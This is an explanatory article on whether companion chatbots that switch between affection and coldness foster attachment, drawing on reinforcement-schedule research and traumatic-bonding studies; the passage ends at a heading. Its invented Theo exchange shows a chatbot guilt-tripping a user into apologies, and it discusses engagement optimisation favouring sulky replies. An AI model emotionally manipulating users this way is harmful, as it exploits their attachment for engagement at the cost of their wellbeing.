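# Intermittent warmth and hostility in chatbots and the formation of attachment

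## Companion chatbots, attachment and the question of inconsistent warmth

Companion chatbots are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some are affectionate at one moment and cold, jealous or insulting at another. Psychologists have proposed that this kind of treatment can make people stay, because unpredictable rewards keep a behaviour going and because some people become strongly attached to partners who are alternately kind and cruel. It is much less clear whether either idea applies to chatbots.

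The following exchange is invented. Dana has used a companion chatbot called Theo for two months, and writes one evening that a presentation at work went well. Theo replies, "I thought about you all morning. I'm so proud of you." The next evening Dana mentions dinner with friends and gets "Have fun. You obviously don't need me." Dana had meant to send only one message that evening, but apologises and gets "Fine." Dana's third message, a longer apology, gets "Come here. I could never stay angry with you."

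### Where the persona comes from

Theo, like all the main companions now on the market, is a language model playing a character. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each word fragment) comes next. The software picks a word in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous quantity of books, websites and other writing and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that writing well. The Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, points out in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that popular training datasets contain large quantities of abusive and sexually explicit text.

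A company usually gives the model a persona partly through written instructions, which cover details such as a name, a history and a way of talking. The software places these instructions ahead of the conversation each time the model produces a reply. Users can often write them themselves. On Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, they supply a character's personality, background and manner of speech, as Liu Jia (2026) explains in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("An AI star company files for bankruptcy"). Some companions come with invented families and others say they have anxiety or depression, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025).

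The other way is further training on examples the company prefers. Xie and Pentina (2022), in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, describe this approach in an early version of Replika, another popular companion app. Its developers further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on conversations that users had shared, and had the app favour replies that had received a high share of upvotes from users.

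Instructions and further training shift the probabilities, but they don't delete what the model learned from the original text. If Theo's instructions describe a jealous lover, mentioning dinner with friends is likely to get a sulky reply, because jealous lovers in the training text tend to respond that way. The software also draws each word by chance from a range of possible words, so the same message can get a tender reply one time and a curt one the next. If a cold reply had a 1-in-20 chance at every turn, someone who sent 60 messages a day would get about three of them, at unpredictable times. JCOTS stresses that even a model's developers cannot know in advance how it will answer.

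None of this is limited to products sold as companions. *She's Like a Person but Better*, a 2025 interview-based paper on users of companion and general-purpose chatbots, describes people confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika as a writing assistant. The term "companion" therefore has to cover how people use a chatbot as well as how it is designed, though design does seem to matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that when Replika users rated how close they felt to various people and things, they ranked only a family member above their companion, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

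### What counts as attachment

In psychology, attachment is narrower than fondness. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to friends and romantic partners. These researchers look for four markers of attachment.

- **Proximity maintenance** is the effort to stay close to the other. Some of the 14 Replika users whom Xie and Pentina interviewed kept the app open beside them as they worked, and some talked to it every night before sleep.
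- **Separation distress** is the sadness or grief that follows absence or loss. The app Soulmate shut down in 2023, and a user whom Scientific American calls Mike lost Anne, the companion he had created on it. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he told Jaime Banks, a communications researcher. Banks found that the Soulmate users she spoke to understood perfectly well that their companions were not real people. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how companies might end such products more gently, compares the distress of a broken attachment to bereavement.
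- **Safe haven** means turning to the other for comfort when frightened, ill or upset. In posts that *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyses, some teenagers went to a chatbot for comfort and described it as more reliable than the people in their lives.
- **Secure base** is the confidence that a dependable figure gives a person to go off and do other things. One Replika user told Xie and Pentina that the app "encourages me to venture new things", and others said it had made them more open with their friends.

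De Freitas concludes from evidence like this that people's relationships with companions are attachment relationships, while conceding that the secure-base evidence is the most tentative of the four. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, require much stronger evidence. They argue that heavy use, liking and trust establish nothing about attachment. A researcher must show through testing that a person under stress seeks out this particular partner for comfort and explores more freely because of it. A tie that lacks those two functions may still be a lesser kind of bond, but to show this, the researcher must offer the person an alternative partner and see which one they choose.

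Their paper is about robots, but the objection also applies to chatbots, where most of the evidence is people's own reports of feeling close to them. Xie and Pentina found twelve of their interviewees by messaging 42 recent, repeat posters on a Replika forum, who are hardly typical users. Time spent is also a poor measure of attachment. One interviewee had chatted with two Replikas enough to raise them to levels 43 and 37 in the app's scoring, yet reported no attachment to either because they were "merely programs". Experiments tend to capture one marker of attachment at a time. The core measure in Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) was the sadness people felt when conversations ended, which is a proxy for separation distress but does not capture whether the chatbot serves as a secure base.

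### Engagement, churn and revenue

Companies instead measure engagement and churn. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in units such as messages, minutes or return visits. Churn is the share of users who stop using it in a given period. Companies care about churn because it affects how long subscribers keep paying. If an app charges $10 a month and 10% of its subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. Cutting churn to 5% doubles the average stay to twenty months and the total payment to $200.

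Subscriptions of roughly this size are common. Scientific American reports that users pay $10–20 a month for extra control over a companion's looks, traits or voice, and Replika users have to pay to make their companion a "partner" or "spouse". The other main source of income is advertising, which depends more directly on how long people stay in the app. De Freitas writes that companion apps typically make money from engagement, so the companies behind them have an incentive to build features that discourage people from leaving.

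That incentive is real, but Character.AI's history suggests that high engagement doesn't always bring in much revenue. Liu reports that the company's then chief executive said the app had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, and annualised revenue of only a little over $30 million. That is about $1.50 per monthly user per year, and Liu adds that running the service still cost millions of dollars a month. On October 12, 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy to seek a court-supervised sale, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the company's court filings, the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs.

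The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so an app funded by flat monthly fees does best with subscribers who keep paying and chat moderately, whereas an app funded by adverts benefits when users chat for longer. "Optimizing for engagement" could mean increasing either retention or chat time, and a companion that acts sulky might increase chat time while also causing more users to leave.

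### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of companion chatbot use run from 4% to about a third, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The lowest figure comes from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to a Pew Research Center chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to a second Pew chart from the survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

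Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, a broad category that includes asking for advice on important decisions and rehearsing difficult conversations. A third of this group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend. Half of the 27% said talking to the AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, as Kim Da-un (2026) reports in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"). In Britain, around a third of respondents to an AI Security Institute study had used chatbots for emotional support within the past year, JCOTS notes.

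Young people are much more likely than adults to use AI as a companion. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had done so (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of these users did not rate the relationship very highly. In most countries the most common rating was medium, and only 12% of Polish users called the relationship high quality, compared with almost half of Australian users. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though Gallup's researchers caution that the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI use makes them lonelier.

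The question of inconsistent warmth mainly concerns people who have an ongoing relationship with a particular companion chatbot. Their share of US adults is probably closer to the 4% and 9% figures than to the 27%, though even 4% is around ten million people.

### Three patterns that look alike

Put warmth on a scale from −5 (hostile) through 0 (flat) to +5 (loving), and consider five replies in a row from each of three companions:

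| Companion | Warmth of five replies | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Loving now and then, otherwise flat | 5, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 2 |
| Loving, then wounding, then loving | 5, 5, −5, 5, 0 | 2 |

A companion chatbot that is only sometimes loving rewards the user on an unpredictable schedule. Research on learning predicts that the user will keep sending messages, even if the chatbot is never hurtful. Warmth is not the only possible reward. Scientific American states that companion apps insert random delays before replies to similar effect, though it doesn't name an app that does so.

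Alternating kindness with harm requires the −5. The predicted attachment is usually called traumatic bonding, in which a person becomes strongly attached to someone more powerful who injures and then comforts them. In Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, some Replika users said their companion behaved like an abusive partner.

A companion's tone can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. A software update may change its voice overnight, or the word "anxiety" may trigger a canned self-help paragraph in the middle of an intimate conversation. Xie and Pentina's interviewees complained of both. One spoke of "post-update blues", and the researchers classify such abrupt changes as disrupting attachment. De Freitas raises the opposite possibility, that unreliable support makes people anxious about the relationship and leads them to seek more reassurance from it. Xie and Pentina's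 fourteen interviews are too few to show which effect is more common.

A single conversation can fit more than one of these descriptions. Accidental variation could affect a user exactly as a deliberate schedule would, provided that the user values the warmth and gets it by sending messages. Dana's evening with Theo contains a hurtful reply, so it has some of the alternation of kindness and harm. The warmth was also contingent, meaning that it depended on something Dana did. If two apologies always restored Theo's warmth, it would be contingent but entirely predictable, and the research on unpredictable rewards would have little relevance.

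### The three questions

Steadiness is a strong rival to intermittent warmth as an explanation for why users become attached to companions. De Freitas attributes companions' appeal to constant availability, validation and the absence of judgment, and the teenagers on Reddit valued reliability. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to steady or intermittent warmth with the same average level, as in the table, but none appears to exist. Without one, a finding that users of volatile companions are more attached could mean that attached users put up with more volatility, or that the volatile companions were warmer overall.

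Optimization could produce a moody companion even if nobody at the company wants one. If software adjusts a chatbot to get more messages, and a user sends three messages when it sulks but would have sent one if it had been kind, the adjustments will favour sulking. They will favour it less if the user cancels a week later and the company also counts cancellations. The outcome therefore depends on what the company measures, over how long a period, and how many users react this way.

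One cold reply from a chatbot is weak evidence because each reply depends so much on chance. An outsider would need many conversations to tell a pattern of jealous replies from random variation, and would usually have to work without seeing the persona's instructions. The company has the instructions and the logs, so it could check whether its chatbot becomes colder when users say goodbye or warmer when they pay.

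## Why unpredictable rewards make behaviour persist

The claim that a chatbot could keep people typing by alternating between warmth and hostility rests on experiments with rats and pigeons. Around 1930, the psychologist B. F. Skinner was giving rats a food pellet each time they pressed a bar. One Saturday afternoon he started to run out of pellets, which he made himself, so he rewarded only the first press after each minute. To his amazement, the rats pressed more. Ferster and Skinner (1957) followed this up in *Schedules of Reinforcement* with about 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of hungry pigeons pecking a key for food.

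### The four basic schedules

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Continuous reinforcement rewards every response, extinction rewards none, and intermittent reinforcement rewards only some. Ferster and Skinner's four basic intermittent schedules differ in whether the requirement is a number of responses or an amount of time, and in whether it is fixed or varies around an average.

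| Schedule | Which response earns the reward | Typical behaviour | A chatbot version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-ratio | The last of a set number, such as every 100th peck | Fast, with a pause after each reward | Every fourth message gets a warm reply |
| Variable-ratio | The last of a number that varies around an average | Fast and steady, with hardly any pausing | Each message has a 1-in-4 chance of a warm reply |
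| Fixed-interval | The first after a set time since the last reward | Slow after a reward, then faster as the next one approaches | The first message after an hour gets a warm reply |
| Variable-interval | The first after a time that varies around an average | Moderate and steady | Warmth returns after an unpredictable wait |

Fixed schedules produce lulls because the animal can learn when no reward is due. *Reinforcement Schedules*, an open textbook chapter, relates the length of the pause on a fixed-ratio schedule to the number of responses required. On a variable schedule, the next response might bring a reward, even straight after the last one, so there is no obvious time to pause.

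How much a user gains by sending more messages depends on whether a chatbot's warmth follows the number of messages or the passage of time. Suppose each of Theo's replies has a 1-in-4 chance of being warm. Someone who sends 40 messages in an hour can expect ten warm replies, against five for someone who sends 20. But if Theo stays cold for half an hour on average, whatever the user writes, the extra 20 messages gain almost nothing. A chatbot whose tone varies because the software picks words by chance is closer to the first case, a variable-ratio schedule, which produces the fastest steady responding in animals.

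### When the rewards stop

Those patterns describe behaviour while the rewards keep coming. During extinction, when the rewards stop, animals that earned them only some of the time usually keep responding for longer than animals that earned them every time. Most comparisons with chatbots are based on this partial-reinforcement extinction effect, which psychologists have been arguing about since at least the 1940s.

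*Extinction from a rationalist perspective* (Gallistel, 2012) reproduces data from pigeon experiments that Gibbon and colleagues published in 1977 and 1980. A key lit up in each trial, and the birds came to peck at it. Food followed the light on every trial for some birds and on as few as one trial in ten for others. Then the food stopped. The rarer it had been, the more trials the pecking took to fade, and the relationship was close to proportional.

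Extinction took about the same number of missed rewards whatever the schedule. Missed rewards are the number of trials without food during extinction multiplied by the earlier chance of food on each trial. The pecking rate halved after roughly 50 missed rewards, which is about 50 trials for a bird used to food every time and about 500 for a bird used to food one time in ten. Rats behave similarly: compared with rats fed on every trial, those fed on 33% of trials took about three times as many trials to start giving up, and those fed on 20% took five times as many.

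### Prediction error and dopamine

It's tempting to explain all this with prediction error, the quantity at the centre of most modern theories of reward learning:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

After each outcome, the learner shifts the expectation by some fraction of the error. If a warm reply counts as 1 and a cold one as 0, the user of a companion that is always warm comes to expect 1, and the errors shrink to zero. With a companion that is warm one time in four, the expectation hovers around 0.25, so each warm reply brings an error of about +0.75 and each cold one about −0.25. These errors cancel out over time, but the user keeps getting pleasant surprises, unlike the user of the steady companion.

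That might make the warm moments more striking, but it does not explain persistence. Suppose both companions turn permanently cold, each cold reply lowers the user's expectation by 10%, and people stop writing once it falls below 0.05. An expectation that starts at 1 takes 29 cold replies to fall that far, while one that starts at 0.25 takes 16. The formula therefore predicts that the user of the steady companion will keep writing longer, whereas pigeons and rats persist longer after intermittent rewards. Gallistel raises the same objection to any theory in which each missing reward cancels part of the effect of an earlier one.

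Dopamine may partly explain why behaviour persists when rewards are unpredictable. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards, and with learning the response shifts to whatever cue predicts the reward. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* argues that this shift could keep reinforcing behaviour on trials without a reward. The cue appears every time even though the reward doesn't, so reinforcement at the cellular level would be continuous. In a chat app, the cue might be a notification or the dots that show a reply is coming. The hypothesis also predicts that people with a weak dopamine response to cues will learn more slowly from intermittent rewards and give up sooner when the rewards stop.

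Irregular bursts of dopamine do not seem to be enough by themselves to make behaviour persist, though. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, mice pressed a lever to receive pulses of light that directly excited their dopamine neurons. Schedules that prevented prompt delivery of the pulses disrupted the pressing. This casts some doubt on the popular idea that people keep checking an app because of unpredictable "hits" of dopamine, although the schedules varied delay and effort and did not isolate uncertainty.

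### Four explanations of the extinction effect

The oldest of the main explanations is that the animal has trouble noticing that the rewards have stopped. O. H. Mowrer and Helen Jones proposed a version of this in 1945. For example, if Theo has always been warm, one cold reply shows that something has changed. But if Theo has been warm one time in four, there is still a 5.6% chance of ten cold replies in a row at that same rate (0.75 to the 10th power), and it takes an eleventh to bring the probability below 5%.

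| Old chance of a warm reply | Cold replies in a row before the probability drops below 5% | Warm replies missed by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 11 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 |

The last column barely changes across the intermittent schedules, which roughly matches the pigeon data. But the pigeons missed about 50 rewards before their pecking halved, while by this calculation at most three missed rewards should be enough to notice the change. Even birds that had been fed on every trial kept pecking for dozens of trials after the food stopped. The difficulty of noticing that rewards have stopped can explain why extinction takes longer after thin schedules than after rich ones, but probably not why it takes as long as it does.

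*Chapter 6: Resistance to Extinction*, from a University of Louisiana textbook, describes a test of this idea. Dyal and Sytsma gave two groups of animals one session of continuous reward and one of partial reward, in opposite orders, and then stopped the rewards. The animals that had the partial session last persisted longer. Mowrer and Jones would expect this, since going from occasional rewards to none is a smaller change than going from constant rewards to none. The result also suggests that people would keep using a companion chatbot longer if it was reliable for a month, erratic for a month and then cold than if the erratic month came first.

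Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon published a related but more mathematical theory, the rate account, in 2000. They propose that animals track the rate of reward, and that a drop takes longer to detect when the rate was low to begin with. In the 2012 paper, Gallistel treats the animal as choosing between two descriptions of its history, one with a single constant reward rate and one with a rate before a change, a rate after it and the time of the change. The more complicated description will always fit the past at least slightly better, so a well-designed learner should adopt it only when the improvement outweighs the added complexity. When rewards are sparse, it takes longer to gather enough evidence for that.

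Abram Amsel's frustration theory emphasises emotion. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* explains that someone who expects a reward and doesn't get it feels frustrated. After a few such disappointments, they begin to anticipate the frustration as well as the reward, and are torn between carrying on and giving up. If they carry on and the reward eventually comes, they learn to keep going while frustrated. An animal that always got its reward has had no such practice, so it gives up sooner when the rewards stop. *Frustrative nonreward*, a 2026 review, reports good evidence that emotion is involved, at least in rats running down an alley for food. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, eliminated the extinction effect, and so did damage to the hippocampus.

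E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory explains persistence through memory rather than frustration. An animal remembers how the last trial ended, and that memory becomes one of the cues for what to do next. Under partial reward, an unrewarded trial often comes just before a rewarded one, so animals learn to respond when they remember getting nothing. Animals rewarded on every trial have no chance to learn this. *Avian Emotions* notes that this kind of carry-over can operate when trials are seconds or minutes apart, and can be mistaken for an emotional effect. Messages within a chat are that close together, so Capaldi's mechanism could apply within a conversation even if frustration matters more from one day to the next.

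There is fairly strong evidence that the rate of reward alone does not explain persistence. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb compared a cue that brought one food pellet with a cue that brought two, and found no reliable difference in extinction despite the twofold difference in reward rate. In 2019 Chan and Harris matched the overall reward rate of two cues, one followed by food every time and one only sometimes. Responding to the inconsistent cue still took longer to extinguish, which suggests that inconsistency can have an effect of its own. This is the closest animal equivalent to the missing chatbot experiment, which would keep average warmth equal and vary only its consistency.

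But accounts based purely on trials have problems too. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a University of Sydney thesis, found the effect even when rewards continued at a much lower rate instead of stopping. The thesis concludes that animals learn both how likely a reward is on each trial and how long to expect to wait for one.

If chatbot users persist because they haven't noticed that the companion has stopped being affectionate, the company could get them to stop by announcing the change. An announcement would do less if users have learned to keep going through frustration.

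### Richer rewards can be harder to give up

Research on behavioural momentum often finds that behaviour persists more when rewards have been frequent than when they have been scarce. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* explains that the theory compares behaviour to a moving object, with the response rate as its velocity and the reward rate as its mass. Behaviour that has brought frequent rewards in a particular setting has more mass, so it is harder to disrupt.

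*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* points out that free rewards, or rewards for doing something else, should also make a behaviour more persistent while lowering its rate, and that clinicians have documented this pattern in patients. If Theo sends an affectionate good-morning message regardless of what Dana does, Dana might write less often but find the habit of using the app harder to break. A steadily warm companion gives many such rewards.

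The two bodies of research are less contradictory than they look. John Nevin and Timothy Shahan's model of extinction contains both effects, and when there is no alternative source of reward it reduces to

Bₜ / B₀ = 10^(−t(c + dr)/√r)

Here B₀ is the response rate before the rewards stopped, Bₜ is the rate after a time t without them, and r is the old reward rate. The constant c measures the disruption caused by breaking the link between behaviour and reward, and d measures how noticeable the sudden absence of rewards is. A higher r increases persistence through the √r in the denominator but reduces it through the dr in the numerator. The two effects balance at r = c/d, where persistence is greatest.

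If c is 1 and d is 0.01, values chosen for convenience, the peak comes at 100 rewards an hour. After one unit of time, behaviour that used to earn 100 rewards an hour is still at 63% of its old rate, while behaviour that used to earn either 4 or 2,500 an hour is down to 30%. Whether making rewards less frequent makes someone more persistent depends on which side of the peak they start from, and nobody seems to know where the peak would be for warmth from a chatbot.

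Rewarding a behaviour only some of the time does not always make it persist longer once the rewards stop. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports that partial reward led to faster extinction in toads. In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, partial reinforcement made no difference to how mice lost a learned fear. In children, experimenters often failed to find the effect when they measured the speed or force of lever pulls, but found it when they counted pulls or trials until the child quit. I expect results for chatbots to depend similarly on the measure of use, such as messages sent or days until a user leaves.

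### Slot machines and social media

Skinner applied the idea to gambling early on. He wrote that a casino that can't get people to hand over money for nothing can do just as well by "returning part of the patron's money on a variable-ratio schedule" (quoted in Knapp, 1997, *Behaviorism and Public Policy*). Slot machines pay out rarely and unpredictably, and people keep playing through long losing runs. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to stop responding once rewards cease. Gambling may make people persistent, or persistent people may gamble more. The same paper cites researchers who describe the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling as sparse.

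Writers often extend the slot-machine comparison to social media, with likes as the payout. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested part of it on more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. In their model, posting takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, so the model predicts that people who have been getting more likes will post again sooner. It fitted the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. When a user's recent rewards had been high, the gap before the next post was shorter by about 18%, or roughly eight hours.

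The team also ran an experiment, which helps rule out other reasons popular users might post more. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted, and the software gave each post a random number of likes, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. Gaps between posts were 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes. The two ranges are equally wide, so the average number of likes changed but the variability did not. The experiment is good evidence that people post faster for more reward. It did not test whether unpredictable likes are better than predictable ones at keeping people posting, which is the part of the slot-machine comparison that matters for chatbots that switch unpredictably between warmth and hostility.

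In a follow-up, *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The models that fit best combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace regardless of likes, and they fit better than the Lindström model. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit, and there was some evidence that they reacted less when a post got fewer likes than expected. Heavy use can therefore continue when likes are scarce without unpredictable rewards being the cause. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between their measures of learning and users' wellbeing, though they caution that the study may have been too small to detect one.

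### Persistence is not affection

*The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) reports experiments in which people repeatedly chose between options, one of which the researchers were trying to promote. Rewarding the promoted option only some of the time made people more likely to stick with it after the rewards stopped, but less likely to choose it during training, and the second effect was much larger. In a second experiment, partial rewards reduced choice of the promoted option overall when the alternative was attractive and increased it when the alternative was unattractive. If people respond to chatbots the same way, an unreliable companion would tend to lose users who have good friends or a steadier app, and keep those who have neither.

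Lever presses, pecks and posts do not measure attachment either. Dana might send Theo eleven messages in a row without a warm reply out of devotion, but also out of annoyance or to check whether the app is broken. Continued messaging resembles proximity maintenance, but an animal can keep pressing a lever without finding comfort in it or becoming more confident elsewhere. Psychologists have studied whether alternating kindness and cruelty makes people love someone, as well as making them slow to leave, but mainly in abusive relationships.

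## Attachment to people whose kindness is inconsistent

In 1981 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter tried to explain why some women still love men who beat them, and often go back to them. They called the process traumatic bonding and argued that it needs two conditions. According to *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* (Reid, Haskell and colleagues, 2013), the first is a marked imbalance of power, in which the victim feels more and more helpless, and the second is abuse that alternates with kind or neutral treatment.

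### How the bond is supposed to form

Henderson (1994), in *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not*, a thesis on women who had left abusive partners, describes how the weaker partner comes to think badly of herself and to feel that she couldn't manage alone. She therefore relies on him more, which makes leaving harder. Meanwhile, he comes to overestimate his own power, and the gap between them widens.

The second condition takes effect after an attack, when a violent man often apologises, promises to change and declares his love. For a while he resembles the husband his wife had hoped for, and his kindness relieves the fear he caused. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes stronger because something unpleasant stops. On the warmth scale, a man who goes from 0 to +4 improves by 4 points, while one who goes from −5 to +4 improves by 9, though both end up equally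 kind.

It is less obvious why this should produce love. *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia article by Gilbert Reyes, describes a learning account in which the abuser punishes the victim, stops when she complies, and then lavishes affection on her whatever she does. Only stopping the punishment rewards a particular behaviour, compliance. Learning theory can therefore explain why she gives in, and perhaps why she stays, but not on its own why she misses him. Dutton and Painter used Bowlby's attachment theory to explain that. Bowlby thought that danger itself makes people seek out an attachment figure, and that the strength of a bond has little to do with how well the figure treats them.

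The theory also predicts that after she leaves, her fear will fade first and her attachment will then become apparent. She will dwell on the good times, remember the violence differently and think it less likely to happen again. Dutton and Painter compared the bond to an elastic band that stretches as she moves away and then snaps her back. Under extinction, the attachment would instead fade gradually.

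### The 1993 test

The main test of the theory is Dutton and Painter's *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993). They interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners and followed up with them six months later. Fifty of the partners had been physically violent. Questionnaires covered physical and psychological abuse, power, investment in the relationship, and the women's personal histories and finances. They also used a scale to detect people who give the answers they think will look good.

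Henderson, who worked with data from the same project, describes how it scored intermittency. Each woman recalled the first, worst and last incidents of abuse. She rated how her partner had treated her before, during and after each one, from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). The score for an incident was the difference between her "during" and "after" ratings, and the researchers averaged the three scores. A partner rated −5 during each incident and +4 afterwards would score 9, while one rated −4 during and −3 afterwards would score 1.

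The project measured the women's lingering attachment with 20 statements, such as "I frequently find myself wondering what he is doing" and "Without him I have nothing to live for". The women rated how well each matched their feelings. The statements are mostly about longing and preoccupation, which are fairly close to separation distress, but they don't show whether a woman would turn to this man for comfort or draw any confidence from him.

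After six months, the women's attachment had fallen by about 27%. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variance in their attachment scores at that point. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74, which is very high for a study of people's feelings. Dutton and Painter report that intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

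I wouldn't put much weight on the 55%, though. The women rated their partners' behaviour from memory, and a woman who still loves a man may remember his apologies as warmer than they were. Her attachment would then raise her intermittency score, rather than intermittency strengthening her attachment. The theory predicts that attachment distorts memory this way, which makes the problem worse. The study also excluded women still living with their abusers, who may have been the most strongly attached. It had no comparison group of women who had left unhappy but non-abusive relationships, so it's hard to know whether a 27% fall in six months is slow.

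Henderson's own results are much weaker. Among 63 women from the project, she found no consistent link between abuse and emotional involvement. Women whose partners had been more intermittent were slightly more likely to expect a reconciliation, but the correlation was 0.19 (under 4% of the variance) and not statistically significant. She analyzed the abuse measures one at a time and used several outcomes, so her results don't directly contradict the 55%. But if intermittency were as powerful as the theory implies, its effect should have been clearer in largely the same women.

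Only four of the 63 women in Henderson's study had gone back to their partners after six months. Other studies over similar periods found return rates of between 22% and 78%. Henderson's study therefore provides little evidence on whether intermittent abuse makes women return, which was much of what the theory was meant to explain.

### Large swings and unpredictable ones

The intermittency score measures the size of the swings in a partner's behaviour but not their timing. A man who beats his wife every payday and brings her flowers the next morning would score 9 or 10, even though she could predict both. Another man might vary at random between mildly irritable and mildly pleasant and score 2. The 1993 test therefore concerns extremes of behaviour rather than the unpredictability studied in research on variable schedules.

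In a companion paper, *The Battered Woman Syndrome*, Dutton and Painter (1993) used the same design with 50 battered women and 25 who had suffered emotional abuse. They found that the predictability of the abuse was unrelated to their measure of intermittency. So even if intermittency does strengthen attachment, this evidence concerns the alternation of kindness and harm, and does not support the idea that unpredictability strengthens attachment.

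The psychologist Lenore Walker described battered woman syndrome as a set of lasting psychological effects of abuse. Walker (1983), in *Victimology and the Psychological Perspectives of Battered Women*, reported that it occurs in women from all demographic groups. She also proposed the cycle of violence, in which tension builds, the man attacks, and a period of contrition follows before tension builds again. In a regular cycle, a woman would have some idea when to expect kindness, as a pigeon does with food on a fixed schedule. Dutton and Painter proposed that intermittency, rather than the cycle, was the main cause of the syndrome.

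It was probably right to drop the cycle as a general description of abusive relationships. *Co-Occurrence of Violence on the Severity of Abuse in Intimate Relationships* concludes that it has little empirical validity and doesn't match the full experience of abused women. In the cycle model, the calm phases get shorter and the violence gets worse, but more recent work has found that violence can also be isolated, stable or declining.

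Daily records are better than interviews about the past for studying timing. Katerndahl, Burge and colleagues (2010), in *Complex Dynamics in Intimate Partner Violence*, followed 16 women to find out whether violence was periodic, as the cycle implies, or chaotic or random, as two other theories imply. *Using complexity science to examine three dynamic patterns of intimate partner violence* (2015) extended this to 200 women, who answered a daily telephone survey for 12 weeks.

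A later paper, *Psychometrics of the Violence Nonlinear Dynamics Scale* (Katerndahl, Burge and colleagues, 2019), states that daily violence generally follows a nonlinear pattern, and that the degree of nonlinearity sometimes predicts patients' outcomes better than how often or how badly their partners hurt them. It is therefore plausible that the pattern of mistreatment matters in its own right. But "outcomes" is a broad term, and a pattern that makes someone ill or anxious need not make her more attached. A diary study that recorded kindness as well as violence, and measured attachment at the beginning and end, would test traumatic bonding far better than the 1993 interviews did.

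### Young animals and punishing caregivers

Supporters of the theory rely heavily on animal experiments, which avoid the problem of memory. Henderson describes research from Harry Harlow's laboratory in which artificial mothers punished infant monkeys by blasting them with air, pushing out brass spikes or hurling them to the floor. The infants kept attaching themselves to these mothers anyway.

The monkey experiments show that attachment can survive punishment, but not that punishment strengthens it, which would require infants to cling more to a punishing mother than to a harmless one. The infants also had nowhere else to go. Bowlby would expect a frightened infant to run to its mother even if she had frightened it, whether the punishment came at random or at regular intervals.

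In a 1955 experiment, dogs that people sometimes indulged and sometimes punished became significantly more oriented towards humans than dogs that people always indulged. The first group was treated worse on average, so this looks like evidence that a mixture of good and bad treatment can increase approach. However, the mixed treatment was both more punishing and less consistent. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed another group that got the same punishments on a predictable schedule. A dog might also pay close attention to people because it is wary of them.

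Rajecki, Lamb and Obmascher reviewed studies of this kind in 1978 and found that infant birds, dogs and monkeys became more attached when they were maltreated intermittently. According to Henderson, they concluded that abuse would prevent bonding only if it was persistent and consistently punitive and the infant had another figure to attach to. The last condition matters for adults because most of them know other people. It also resembles the finding from choice experiments that people are most likely to stay with occasional rewards when their alternatives are poor.

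Henderson included the animal studies for completeness but argued that researchers should stop doing experiments on animals that they would consider unethical to do on people. Nobody is likely to run the dog experiment again with better controls.

### Other reasons to stay, and to go on loving

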